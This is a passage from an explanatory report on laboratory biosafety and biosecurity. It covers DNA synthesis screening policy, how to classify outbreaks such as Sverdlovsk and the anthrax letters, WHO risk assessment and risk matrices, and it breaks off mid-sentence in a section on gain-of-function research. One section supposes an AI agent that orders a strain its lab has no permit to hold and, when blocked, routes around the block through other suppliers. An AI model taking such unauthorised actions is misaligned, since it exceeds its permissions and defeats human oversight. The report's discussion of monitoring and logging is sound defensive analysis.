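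A laboratory also has to decide how openly to share its inventory. Firefighters need to know what they might breathe in, and people living nearby may feel entitled to know what is stored near them. WHO treats the inventory of high-consequence material as sensitive information that only a few selected people should see. It also notes that public registers of facilities and their activities may conflict with security. A reasonable compromise is to give each group the information it would act on. The fire brigade needs to know the precautions for each room, and neighbours need to know how the laboratory would warn them, but neither needs to know where a particular vial is stored.

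The conflict is harder to resolve during an outbreak. Laboratories have to exchange samples and information quickly to develop tests, but each additional laboratory with a sample is another place where someone could lose or steal it. If the disease is already spreading, withholding samples may lead to more deaths than sharing them, because a thief would gain little from a virus that is already widespread. The risk of theft matters more when the pathogen exists only in a few freezers.

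### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biosecurity also applies to companies that may never handle a live pathogen. Instead of extracting a gene from an organism, a researcher can send its sequence, the order of its chemical letters, to a company that makes the DNA and ships it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how suppliers such as his own company screen these orders. They check whether the sequence is associated with a pathogen, a toxin or another biological risk, mostly by comparing it with databases of known ones. If a sequence raises concern, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

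Screening fits awkwardly into ISO's definition of biosecurity because there is no material yet to lose or steal. It fits WHO's definition more easily because that one includes technology and information. The main purpose of screening is to stop customers with bad intentions, but it can also catch honest mistakes. Gammack mentions people who request a dangerous sequence by accident, and *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a programme page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers both unintentional and deliberate misuse.

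Screening began as a voluntary practice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that the technology could be misused. By the mid-2000s, private groups were developing screening software for gene synthesis companies. Many suppliers now belong to a consortium with a common protocol, but Gammack calls this largely an honour system. Screening costs money and delays orders, so companies that skip it may win customers from those that screen.

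In April 2024, a US government framework then required researchers, as a condition of federal life-science funding, to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it only from suppliers that followed the framework's rules. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies.

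The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. It takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that campaigns for legislation on the subject, sets out the main rules. Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, its chemical relative RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

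- run every order of 50 or more chemical letters through a screening system that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop machine may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

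The Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026) describes the policy as making voluntary screening mandatory. This overstates the change, because the 2024 framework had already made screening a condition of federal funding. But suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance under that framework, whereas NIST will now write the standards and test suppliers and their systems. 王 quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who calls the move to verified screening real progress.

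The policy's largest gap is that it leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Suppliers that serve both markets may choose to screen everyone, but they don't have to. NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding that Endy doubts will arrive in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in Wang's report that the policy applies only in the United States, and that it encourages trade-ins of older benchtop machines but doesn't require them. Before the policy came out, Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, noted more generally that American requirements for market access could spread screening to other countries by giving suppliers there an economic incentive to adopt it.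 The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

Congress could close the domestic gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen both orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and cover every supplier, whoever the buyer is. Compulsory screening has wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter calling for it, whose signatories include leaders of DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial interest in a universal rule, which would remove the price advantage of rivals that don't. Their argument is still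 sound, because a single supplier that doesn't screen could fill the dangerous orders that others refuse.

Even universal screening wouldn't be enough by itself. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit with a programme on DNA security. They have long championed screening and welcome the policy, but they say that new laboratory techniques and more capable AI agents have weakened current screening, and that it could become less robust than they had hoped. One of their goals for 2030 also brings back the conflict over openness. They want to keep malicious buyers unsure which suppliers might let a dangerous order through, but honest researchers have to know which suppliers they are allowed to use.

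### Other meanings of the two words

Outside the laboratory, "biosafety" and "biosecurity" can each mean something different. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty in force since 2003, covers the safe handling and transfer of living organisms modified using modern biotechnology, especially across borders. Genetically modified maize seed is a biosafety matter under the treaty even though maize is not infectious. The treaty mainly addresses effects on wild species, while also taking human health into account. It also covers intentional releases, whereas laboratory biosafety is about unintentional ones. For example, an importing country must have the chance to give or refuse consent before the first shipment of modified seed for planting.

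Biosecurity on a farm means keeping pests and diseases out, so a poultry farmer who makes visitors disinfect their boots is practising it even if theft isn't a concern. In a laboratory, disinfecting boots at the exit would count as biosafety, because it keeps germs in. WHO notes that the agricultural and environmental sense of biosecurity also includes managing modified organisms. A treaty official could therefore describe a shipment of modified fish as a biosafety matter while an agriculture ministry describes it as biosecurity.

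Security writers sometimes stretch "biosecurity" to cover accidents. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* lists a catastrophic accident at a university laboratory among its threats, along with malicious use of AI-designed material and researchers who evade transport rules to avoid delays. Such an accident is a biosafety failure under both ISO's and WHO's main definitions. It also needs a different remedy, because border inspections don't fix faulty laboratory equipment such as a broken biosafety cabinet.

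Translation adds to the confusion. The thesaurus of the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work gives "Biosécurité" as the French for biosafety. An English reader would naturally take it to mean biosecurity, which French laboratory specialists call "biosûreté". French farmers, however, use "biosécurité" for disease control on farms, which English speakers call biosecurity. The correct English translation of "biosécurité" therefore depends on whether the text is about laboratories or farms.

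Other languages often use one word for both ideas, such as "bioseguridad" in Spanish, "Biosicherheit" in German and 生物安全 in Chinese. 王 uses the Chinese word both for the experts who gave the American DNA policy cautious praise and for the staff at research institutions who will have more work because of it. The first group are biosecurity experts in the subheading of the original Science article, as reproduced in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The second group are probably biosafety officers. A Chinese reader can tell the two meanings apart only from context, and a careless translation into English could easily swap them.

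People discussing AI mix up the terms even in English. US senator Jon Ossoff wrote to the White House about "biosafety risks associated with artificial intelligence", but he described the danger that AI could help bad actors obtain biological weapons (Ossoff, 2026). The usage is understandable because AI developers use "safety" for preventing many kinds of harm, including deliberate misuse, and "biosafety" sounds like the biological part of that work. But a laboratory's biosafety officer who hears that a model has passed a "biosafety" test would reasonably expect it to give sound advice about spills, gloves and ventilated cabinets. A model tested only for misuse could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still tell a technician to clean up a spill in a way that infects her.

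## Where accidents end and deliberate acts begin

An act is usually considered deliberate, not accidental, if someone intended to cause harm. Throwing a flask of bacteria at a colleague is therefore a deliberate act, unlike dropping one. WHO applies the same test to threats, which must involve malice.

The line between an accident and a deliberate act is less clear when people do something on purpose and cause harm they didn't want. Suppose a technician skips a decontamination step to catch a train, and a cleaner falls ill. She skipped the step deliberately, but she didn't mean to hurt the cleaner. Her employer could reasonably call this an accident, and the cleaner's lawyer could reasonably call it a deliberate breach.

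### Four meanings of "deliberate"

Deliberate work can cause harm that nobody intended. In April 1955, some 400,000 Americans, mostly schoolchildren, were injected with a polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, and some batches, by accident, still contained live virus. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths.

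Knowingly breaking a rule is enough to meet WHO's definition of misuse, which covers any illegitimate or inappropriate use of material, technology or information that departs from protocols, agreements or codes of conduct. A technician who knowingly breaks protocol because she has a train to catch has arguably misused biological material, although she isn't a threat, because she doesn't intend to harm anyone.

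Knowingly accepting a danger is different from breaking a rule. A scientist may ignore a paperwork rule without endangering anyone, or follow every rule in an experiment she knows is dangerous in ways the rules don't cover. Criminal law calls the conscious acceptance of danger recklessness and distinguishes it from negligence. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, a reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent person isn't aware of the risk but should have been. The technician was reckless if she realized the cleaner might catch something, and negligent if the possibility never occurred to her.

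Finally, a person can intend harm. The usual test counts an event as deliberate only in this case, which is slightly too narrow. A factory owner might keep releasing untreated waste because treatment is expensive, knowing that his neighbours will almost certainly fall ill. He would be glad if they stayed well, but few people would call their illness an accident. The Model Penal Code has a separate category for him, because someone who is practically certain of a result causes it knowingly, even without wanting it. It seems sensible to count harm that a person knew was almost certain as deliberate and reckless harm as accidental, as long as the record shows that the accident was reckless.

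### Seven documented events

The table applies these meanings to seven events. "Unclear" means that published accounts don't settle what the people involved knew.

| Event | Intended the work | Knowingly broke a rule | Knowingly accepted a danger | Intended harm from this event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax release, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Yes | Yes, a weapons treaty | Unclear | No |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
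| SARS infection, Singapore, 2003 | Yes | No sign of it | No sign of it | No |
| SARS infection, Taipei, 2003 | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |
| SARS infections, Beijing, 2004 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Foot-and-mouth escape, Pirbright, 2007 | Yes | Unclear | Probably | No |
| Smallpox vials, Bethesda, found in 2014 | Yes, decades earlier | No sign of it | No sign of it | No |

The April 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg, is the hardest case to classify. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that the bacteria had come through the air. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers worked from interviews with families, gravestones, autopsy notes and a government list of the dead. They identified 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

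Meselson and colleagues then mapped where 66 of these patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Sixty fell within a narrow zone about four kilometres long, running from a military microbiology facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five of the patients lived and worked outside the zone but had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the zone for most of that day but seldom during the rest of the month. They concluded that the spores escaped from the facility on 2 April. Dhawan and colleagues give 3 or 4 April, based on genetic studies, but the wind and the reservists' timetable are better evidence for a particular day.

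In 1994 Meselson and colleagues still didn't know what had caused the release. Kanatjan Alibekov, once a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. His account was probably second-hand, because he worked in the civilian part of the programme and the site was military. Dhawan and colleagues give much the same account and add that staff had complained about airborne spores, clogged filters and neglected maintenance. If this is right, the workers were negligent, and any managers who heard the complaints and carried on were reckless.

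Unlike the workers' lapse, the Soviet state's own conduct was deliberate. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, describe the site as an industrial production facility. Brickley, in *Matthew Meselson*, a profile of the lead investigator, calls the outbreak an accident in the course of weapons work that violated an international agreement. That agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, bans the development and production of such weapons. Weapons are meant to harm people, but nobody meant to harm the workers at the ceramics factory downwind. The test therefore has to be based on intention in the particular event, not the programme behind it, because otherwise every leak from a weapons plant would count as an attack.

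The anthrax letters are the clearest deliberate event in the table. Somebody posted spores to news organisations in September 2001 and to two US senators in October, and five people died. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, as the only attacker. He had died by suicide before prosecutors could charge him. The attribution remains disputed. A committee of the US National Research Council reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from, and some of Ivins's colleagues never believed he did it.

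Nobody doubts that whoever sent the 2001 anthrax letters acted on purpose, but the sender's identity is disputed. If the FBI is right that it was Bruce Ivins, the attacker was an authorised insider who handled anthrax as part of his job, and the crime differed from his ordinary work in little except intention. His aim is less certain. One version of the note told the reader to take penicillin, and investigators suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine. Even a sender who hoped only to frighten people would have acted deliberately, because terror is a harm and he exposed people to spores to cause it. Two of the dead were postal workers, whom he may never have thought about, so the same act could have been negligent towards them and malicious towards the addressees.

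The causes of the SARS infections of 2003 and 2004 ranged from ignorance to a conscious shortcut. The infected student in Singapore was working on West Nile virus and had no reason to suspect that SARS virus had contaminated the samples. Investigators found poor records, faulty equipment and too little training, so the negligence was mostly the laboratory's. In Taipei, a military scientist found a leaking waste bag when he was in a hurry to travel. According to Dhawan and colleagues, he disinfected the spill inadequately and without the right protective equipment, then flew to a conference in Singapore. A specialist would almost certainly have known that he was skipping precautions, and probably that this was dangerous. But he endangered himself first, which suggests haste or overconfidence.

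In Beijing, staff relied on an unverified solution to kill the SARS virus. This was negligent if they assumed the solution worked and reckless if they knew that nobody had checked. Eleven people caught SARS, including one student's mother, who died after nursing her daughter.

At Pirbright in southern England, foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a damaged wastewater pipe that ran from a vaccine factory owned by Merial to a treatment plant at the neighbouring Institute for Animal Health. Floodwater and construction vehicles carried contaminated mud towards nearby farms, and the outbreak led to the slaughter of 1,578 animals. Each organisation blamed the other. Dhawan and colleagues write that the damage to the pipes was a long-standing problem, known but not repaired. That looks reckless, but the people who knew about the damage may not have known how much live virus went down the pipes,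 and the people who handled the virus may not have known about the damage. In that case, nobody consciously accepted the danger, even though the two organisations had all the facts between them.

In July 2014, staff clearing out a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. The vials apparently dated from the 1950s, when laboratories could legitimately keep the virus. By 2014 an international agreement allowed stocks only at the two WHO centres. CDC found live virus in two of the vials, but there was no sign that anyone had caught the disease. This was a failure of biosecurity because the institution had lost track of dangerous material, even though the only deliberate act was storing it.

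### WHO's definition of an accident

WHO (2022) defined an accident as an unintended occurrence that could result in harm. The laboratory guidance that WHO published two years later defines it as an inadvertent, unintentional or negligent occurrence that results in actual harm or in one of several other outcomes, including theft, misuse and weaponisation. On a quick reading, the later definition makes theft a kind of accident, which can't be right because theft is deliberate.

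A more charitable reading is that the accident is the lapse that lets the theft happen, as when a guard forgets to lock a store and a thief takes a vial. But the definition doesn't specify whose intention counts, so a safety officer could record the event as an accident while a security officer records it as a theft. An institution that added up both sets of records would then count it twice. Recording the lapse and the theft as two linked events would avoid this.

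The newer definition mentions negligence but not recklessness, so it is unclear whether the Taipei scientist's infection counts as an accident, since he took the shortcut deliberately but did not mean to infect himself. The definition also requires a result, so a flask that breaks inside a sealed cabinet and hurts nobody is no longer an accident, although it was under the 2022 wording. WHO would now call it a near miss, which laboratories should still report.

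WHO's inconsistency about whether accidental release is a biosecurity risk also makes it hard to assess likelihood. The 2024 glossary defines the likelihood of a biosecurity incident as the possibility that a "defined actor" will choose a tactic and successfully exploit a vulnerability. A leaking pipe involves no actor or tactic, so an assessor who follows the glossary cannot estimate how likely an accidental release is. WHO may simply want security staff to plan for accidents, and its list of security incidents includes power cuts, which can disable alarms.

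### The argument that origin should not matter

All this sorting may seem beside the point to someone who is ill. The argument for ignoring the origin of an outbreak runs as follows:

1. An outbreak is bad because of the illness, death and disruption it causes.
2. These depend on the agent, the people it reaches and the response, and not on anyone's state of mind.
3. Two outbreaks that are alike in these respects are therefore equally bad, however they began.
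4. Health policy should reduce the harm from outbreaks.
5. Health policy should therefore treat all origins alike.

History suggests that intention is a poor guide to how many people an event will affect. Transformer cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, after Europeans unintentionally brought it to the Americas. In 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst planned to spread smallpox with infected blankets. About a hundred Native Americans died in the Ohio Country that year, and nobody knows how many of those deaths his plan caused. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released waste gas containing *Brucella*, a bacterium that mainly infects livestock. Dhawan and colleagues report 10,528 human cases and no deaths. The anthrax letters, a deliberate attack, infected 22 people.

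Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow, because health policy also has to prevent outbreaks, and how likely they are depends on how they start. A thief may respond to a better lock on a laboratory's door by trying the window, whereas mending one leaking pipe doesn't make the others more likely to leak.

The harm from a release depends partly on intent, because a person who intends harm can choose the target. Alibekov told Frontline that hundreds of thousands of people could have died at Sverdlovsk if the wind had been blowing towards the city. The figure is hard to check, but the wind direction that day was a matter of luck, which an attacker would have tried not to rely on.

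Whether an incident was accidental or deliberate also affects how it might recur. The sender of the anthrax letters posted a second batch about three weeks after the first, and until investigators knew who he was, nobody could rule out a third. Accidents can recur too. Two students at the Beijing laboratory caught SARS in February 2004, before the infections that spread to other people that spring. But finding and repairing a fault stops the accidents it causes, while an attacker can adapt to the repair.

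The most practical difference is in the remedy. Because officials at Sverdlovsk blamed meat, they put up posters about uninspected meat and burned what they found at highway checkpoints, which did nothing about the facility's exhaust. They also gave out antibiotics and vaccinated people, which made sense whatever the source. According to a National Defense University paper, vague attribution can also complicate a proportional response. A state that mistook a neighbour's accident for an attack might retaliate against it.

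The right remedy for a laboratory depends on more than whether an event was accidental or deliberate. Checklists help people who forget, but they do little when someone knows the rule and is in a hurry, or when managers know about a defect and put off the repair. The person in a hurry may need a colleague to take over. WHO recommends that a biosafety officer be independent of the people doing the work, report directly to senior management and have the power to stop the work. That would help against recklessness, unless senior managers are the ones being reckless. None of these measures would do much to stop an employee who wants to cause harm.

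The weakness of this reply is that it may take years to establish an outbreak's origin, if anyone ever does. President Boris Yeltsin attributed the Sverdlovsk outbreak to military work thirteen years after it happened. Medical evidence can also mislead. The largest documented outbreak of inhaled anthrax was the accident at Sverdlovsk, although Dhawan and colleagues write that inhaled anthrax should raise suspicion of a deliberate event because natural cases nearly always affect the skin. An unusual illness may show that an outbreak wasn't natural without showing that anyone intended it. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thinks that methods of attribution have improved since 2001 but are still not fully ready for the next attack.

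Doctors and neighbouring countries need other facts first. Callaway reports in *Death in Siberia lab sparks plague fears, but Russia says no epidemic* that a 28-year-old worker at a plague research institute in Irkutsk died of pneumonia in 2026. Hospitals quarantined more than 200 of her contacts. Outside experts pressed Russia for the genome sequence of whatever had infected her, which would identify the agent but not explain how she caught it. Nearly two weeks after her death, officials had ruled out pneumonic plague but not named a cause, Callaway reports in *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery*.

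### A dangerous step that nobody intended

In every case so far, any intention or carelessness belonged to people. Writing from 2026 on AI agents in biology describes a case that the old distinction between accident and deliberate act doesn't cover. An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal through many steps, using tools such as databases and ordering systems, without a person directing each step. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* warns that agents with broad research goals, outside tools and weak oversight may take dangerous actions that their supervisors neither requested nor expected.

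According to the article, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one, run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism, or released a pathogen.

In a hypothetical case that is hard to classify, a laboratory asks an AI agent to speed up a vaccine project and gives it an account with suppliers. To shorten the tests, the agent orders a strain that the laboratory has no permit to hold. No person intended the order or any harm, so under the usual test any resulting infection would be an accident.

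An AI agent may not behave like other sources of accidents, such as a leaking pipe. If its order fails, it may try a different supplier because its goal hasn't changed. Blocking one route may therefore only divert it to another, as with a thief. The agent still isn't a threat under WHO's definition, which requires malice. The nearest existing category is probably the unwitting insider in ISO's 2026 guidance, but that definition covers only people.

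The article treats the matter as one of systems, incentives, permissions and institutions, and sets aside whether a machine can have a human motive. This is sensible for a laboratory, which can withhold a purchasing account without deciding whether software has intentions. It also keeps attention on the people involved. A supervisor who gave the agent the account and required no approval for orders might be negligent. If she had already seen it place odd orders, she would be reckless. A user who set a vague goal in the hope that the agent would do something terrible would intend harm, even if he never explicitly asked for it.

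Supervisors may also miss the danger because no single step looks wrong. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* describes an agent that retrieves a paper, summarises data, writes a script and queries a database. Each step is unobjectionable, but together they are unsafe. If a different person approves each step, each knows only part of the danger, as may have happened at Pirbright. The article therefore recommends that supervisors judge the plan as it develops, as well as each answer. It acknowledges that monitoring creates privacy problems and false alarms, and that treating ordinary research as suspicious could push that research into less accountable channels.

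The article recommends logging the agent's original goal, every change of plan, requests for further access, and each human approval, refusal and override. These records are mainly meant to let a supervisor step in before anything goes wrong. If the agent could not alter them, they would also help investigators find out after an incident whether a person had asked for the dangerous step, approved it without understanding it, or ignored a warning.

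## How the risk of accidents is assessed

Laboratories assess the risk of an accident one task at a time. WHO's 2020 safety manual describes the assessment as a five-step cycle.

### The five steps

To find out whether a patient's diarrhoea comes from *Salmonella*, a hospital technician puts some of the stool sample on a culture plate and examines what grows.

Her supervisor starts by gathering information about the bacterium and the work. People catch the bacterium by swallowing it, and most healthy adults recover. The manual's questions about the work cover the procedures, equipment, building and staff. Cracked bench tops, for example, are hard to disinfect, and a power cut can stop the ventilation. WHO thinks staff competence probably affects the likelihood of incidents more than anything else. If nobody knows what a sample contains, as in a new outbreak, the laboratory should treat it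 as infectious and ask about the patient's illness and where the sample came from.

The supervisor then judges how likely an exposure or release is and how bad the consequences would be. The result is the initial risk, which is the risk of doing the task with no controls. Few laboratories would work that way, but the initial risk gives them a baseline for judging what their controls achieve.

In this scheme, likelihood means the chance of exposure or release, not of illness. A splash is no more likely when a bacterium can infect people in tiny doses, so the manual counts a low infectious dose under consequences, along with the lack of a vaccine or treatment. An assessor who credits a vaccine with reducing both likelihood and consequences has probably counted it twice.

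The supervisor also has to decide whether the initial risk is acceptable. Beyond what the law requires, WHO leaves this to each organisation.

If the initial risk is too high, the third step is to choose a way to reduce it. Using a killed or harmless organism would eliminate the hazard, but this is useful only for training and would not help the patient. A genetic test would avoid growing the bacteria. A ventilated cabinet would separate them from the technician, and gloves would protect her hands. Good training and written procedures make all of these measures work better.

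In the fourth step, the laboratory selects specific control measures, pays for them, trains the staff and starts using them. If the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is still unacceptable, the laboratory has to add controls or stop the work. WHO warns laboratories not to raise the level of acceptable risk just because they cannot afford the controls.

The last step is review. The supervisor repeats the assessment at regular intervals, and whenever the staff, equipment or procedure changes or an incident shows that he missed something.

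### One task in a risk matrix

Many organisations rate risks with a matrix, a table that combines categories of likelihood and consequences. WHO's example has nine cells, three of which are for negligible consequences. These are the other six, for moderate and severe consequences.

| Consequences | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Medium | High | Very high |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | High |

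Without gloves or handwashing, the technician is likely to get *Salmonella* on her fingers and then in her mouth. Because exposure is likely and the consequence would be moderate (a few days ill at home), the initial risk is high. Gloves, handwashing, a ban on food and phones at the bench, and a coat that stays in the laboratory make exposure unlikely. The residual risk is then low, so a hospital that accepts low risks can let her begin the work.

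If she takes medicine that weakens her immune system, the infection could be severe, so the residual risk is medium even with the same controls. The supervisor might give the task to a colleague or switch to the genetic test.

### Objections to risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions. It also showed mathematically that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order.

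WHO's matrix has no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a laboratory calls an accident unlikely if its yearly probability is below 1 per cent, possible from 1 to 10 per cent, and likely above that. It calls the consequences moderate if up to ten people fall ill and severe if more do.

| Accident | Yearly probability | People ill | Rating | Expected illnesses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
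| One technician infects herself | 0.2 | 1 | High | 0.2 |
| A class of students is infected | 0.02 | 12 | High | 0.24 |
| A contaminated sink infects the night shift | 0.09 | 9 | Medium | 0.81 |
| An infection spreads through the town | 0.005 | 1,000 | Medium | 5 |

The two accidents rated high have the lowest expected harm. A manager who dealt with the high ratings first would put off dealing with the risk to the town. The matrix misranks the accidents because each category covers a wide range and "severe" has no upper limit.

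The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's proof, notes that such errors are possible whenever one risk is rated medium and the other isn't. The explanation assumes that probability and impact are independent. In laboratories they probably aren't, since small spills are common and large outbreaks are rare. When frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, Cox says a matrix can be "worse than useless". He also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10 per cent.

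Talbot, who writes about risk management, accepts Cox's advice to use matrices with caution and to explain the judgements built into them. But he complains that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is a poor example, and that Cox groups probabilities instead of describing levels of likelihood. Better descriptions would help two assessors choose the same cell, but they wouldn't prevent the errors in the table above, which occur even when everyone agrees on the categories. More categories help somewhat. The UK's National Risk Register has five likelihood categories, each covering probabilities five times as high as the one before.

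A better defence of the matrix is that laboratories often use it to compare one task before and after adding controls, as the supervisor did, which is easier than ranking different accidents. A control that only reduces likelihood can never raise the rating, but the rating may miss a real improvement. If a control cuts the yearly probability from 9 per cent to 2 per cent, the accident is still rated "possible".

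WHO calls its matrix a simplified example and tells institutions to acknowledge the limits of whatever method they choose and to keep using professional judgement. This advice is reasonable for *Salmonella* but less helpful for a virus that could cause a pandemic, because the matrix would put millions of deaths in the same row as an outbreak among twelve students.

### Risk groups and biosafety levels

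Laboratories also use two scales that run from 1 to 4. Risk groups rank agents by inherent hazard. Agents in group 1 rarely make healthy people ill, while group 4 includes Ebola virus. Biosafety levels (BSLs) rank facilities by containment, from an open bench at BSL-1 to sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits at BSL-4. Some AI developers later modelled their own safety levels on biosafety levels.

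A group 3 agent does not always need a BSL-3 laboratory, because the risk also depends on the procedure and on who carries it out. A technician who tests a killed sample of a group 3 bacterium may need less containment than a colleague who grows a group 2 bacterium in large volumes and spins it in a centrifuge, which can throw droplets into the air. Earlier editions of WHO's manual used both risk groups and biosafety levels, which have matching numbers. According to the foreword to the 2020 edition, using both led people to think that an agent's risk group directly determined its biosafety level.

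The 2020 manual therefore bases containment on the risk assessment. Every laboratory must meet a set of core requirements. If these don't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the laboratory adds "heightened control measures", and the most dangerous work needs "maximum containment measures". WHO made the change partly so that laboratories in poorer countries could afford to maintain their precautions. An elaborate ventilation system is also of limited use where the electricity often fails.

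The fixed match had advantages, since a manager could follow it without much training and an inspector could check it. The newer approach depends on the assessor's judgement, so two conscientious laboratories could give the same task different containment. Good records of past accidents would help them agree, but the records are poor. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, name unfamiliar methods, resistance to change and inconsistent attitudes to risk among the obstacles to the newer approach.

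### What the accident records contain

For their review, Blacksell and colleagues searched a database of medical papers and three collections of incident reports for laboratory infections and escapes. They included sources in English, Chinese and German, and left out exposures that didn't lead to an infection. Of the 164 reports they identified, 94 described infections in enough detail to use. In these reports, 51 pathogens infected 309 people, eight of whom died. They also found 16 escapes.

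One type of *Salmonella* caused 154 of the infections, half of the total, and 109 of those were part of a single American outbreak among students and laboratory employees in 38 states. Some of those who fell ill were children who lived with the students or employees, and the review didn't count them separately.

Risk group 2 agents caused 81 per cent of the infections, and group 4 agents caused 1 per cent. Far more people work with group 2 agents, often in teaching and hospital laboratories, and they may take less care because they think the risk is low. The higher share of infections therefore doesn't mean that group 2 agents are more dangerous to handle.

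The review attributes 69 per cent of the infections to procedural errors. This category includes suspected errors as well as identified ones, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 16 per cent traced to an accident in the 1951 survey. It also includes 150 of the 154 infections with the most common *Salmonella*. Without those 154, the share falls to about 41 per cent.

The total also depends on what counts as a laboratory infection. The review lists the 10,528 cases from the vaccine factory in Lanzhou as one escape and excludes them from the 309 infections. Including them would make the total about 35 times as large.

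Of the 309 infections, 238 were in the United States and five in all of Africa. American laboratories are unlikely to be so much worse. *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, from the London policy institute Chatham House, notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. A country with honest laboratories and a good reporting system will look more dangerous than one with neither. Blacksell and colleagues think infections may have become less frequent since the mid-century surveys, but warn that the published cases could be "the tip of the iceberg".

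A newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), extends the period to 2024 and covers 250 reports of 712 infections. At the earlier review's average of about 14 infections a year, the extra three years would have added fewer than 50. Most of the increase must come from finding more reports or counting them differently, unless accidents suddenly became much more common. Dhawan and colleagues also report that most causes are unknown or under-reported, which is another reason to doubt the 69 per cent.

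It attributes 276 infections and eight deaths to research laboratories, and 227 infections and five deaths to clinical ones. As with the mid-century surveys, these counts aren't infection rates. If there were 100,000 research workers and a million clinical workers, the infection rate would be about twelve times as high in research. If those numbers were reversed, it would be about eight times as high in clinical work.

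Estimating the rate of laboratory infections requires knowing what share of them people report, as well as how many people work in laboratories. If two laboratories are equally dangerous but one reports every infection and the other reports one in ten, the second will look ten times as safe. Deaths are harder to overlook than a few days of fever, so the share of reported infections that end in death is probably higher than the share of all infections that do. Doctors may also mistake a laboratory infection for one caught elsewhere when the disease is common in the town.

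### The dispute over pandemic influenza

These gaps matter most when a single infection could start a pandemic. In the early 2010s, scientists in the Netherlands and the United States produced versions of H5N1 bird influenza that could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus might become able to spread between people. Critics feared that somebody would catch one of the new viruses in the laboratory and pass it on.

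In October 2014 the US government paused federal funding for some "gain-of-function" research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, meaning work that could make them more harmful or more transmissible. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and published a calculation of the risk:

expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × deaths in the pandemic

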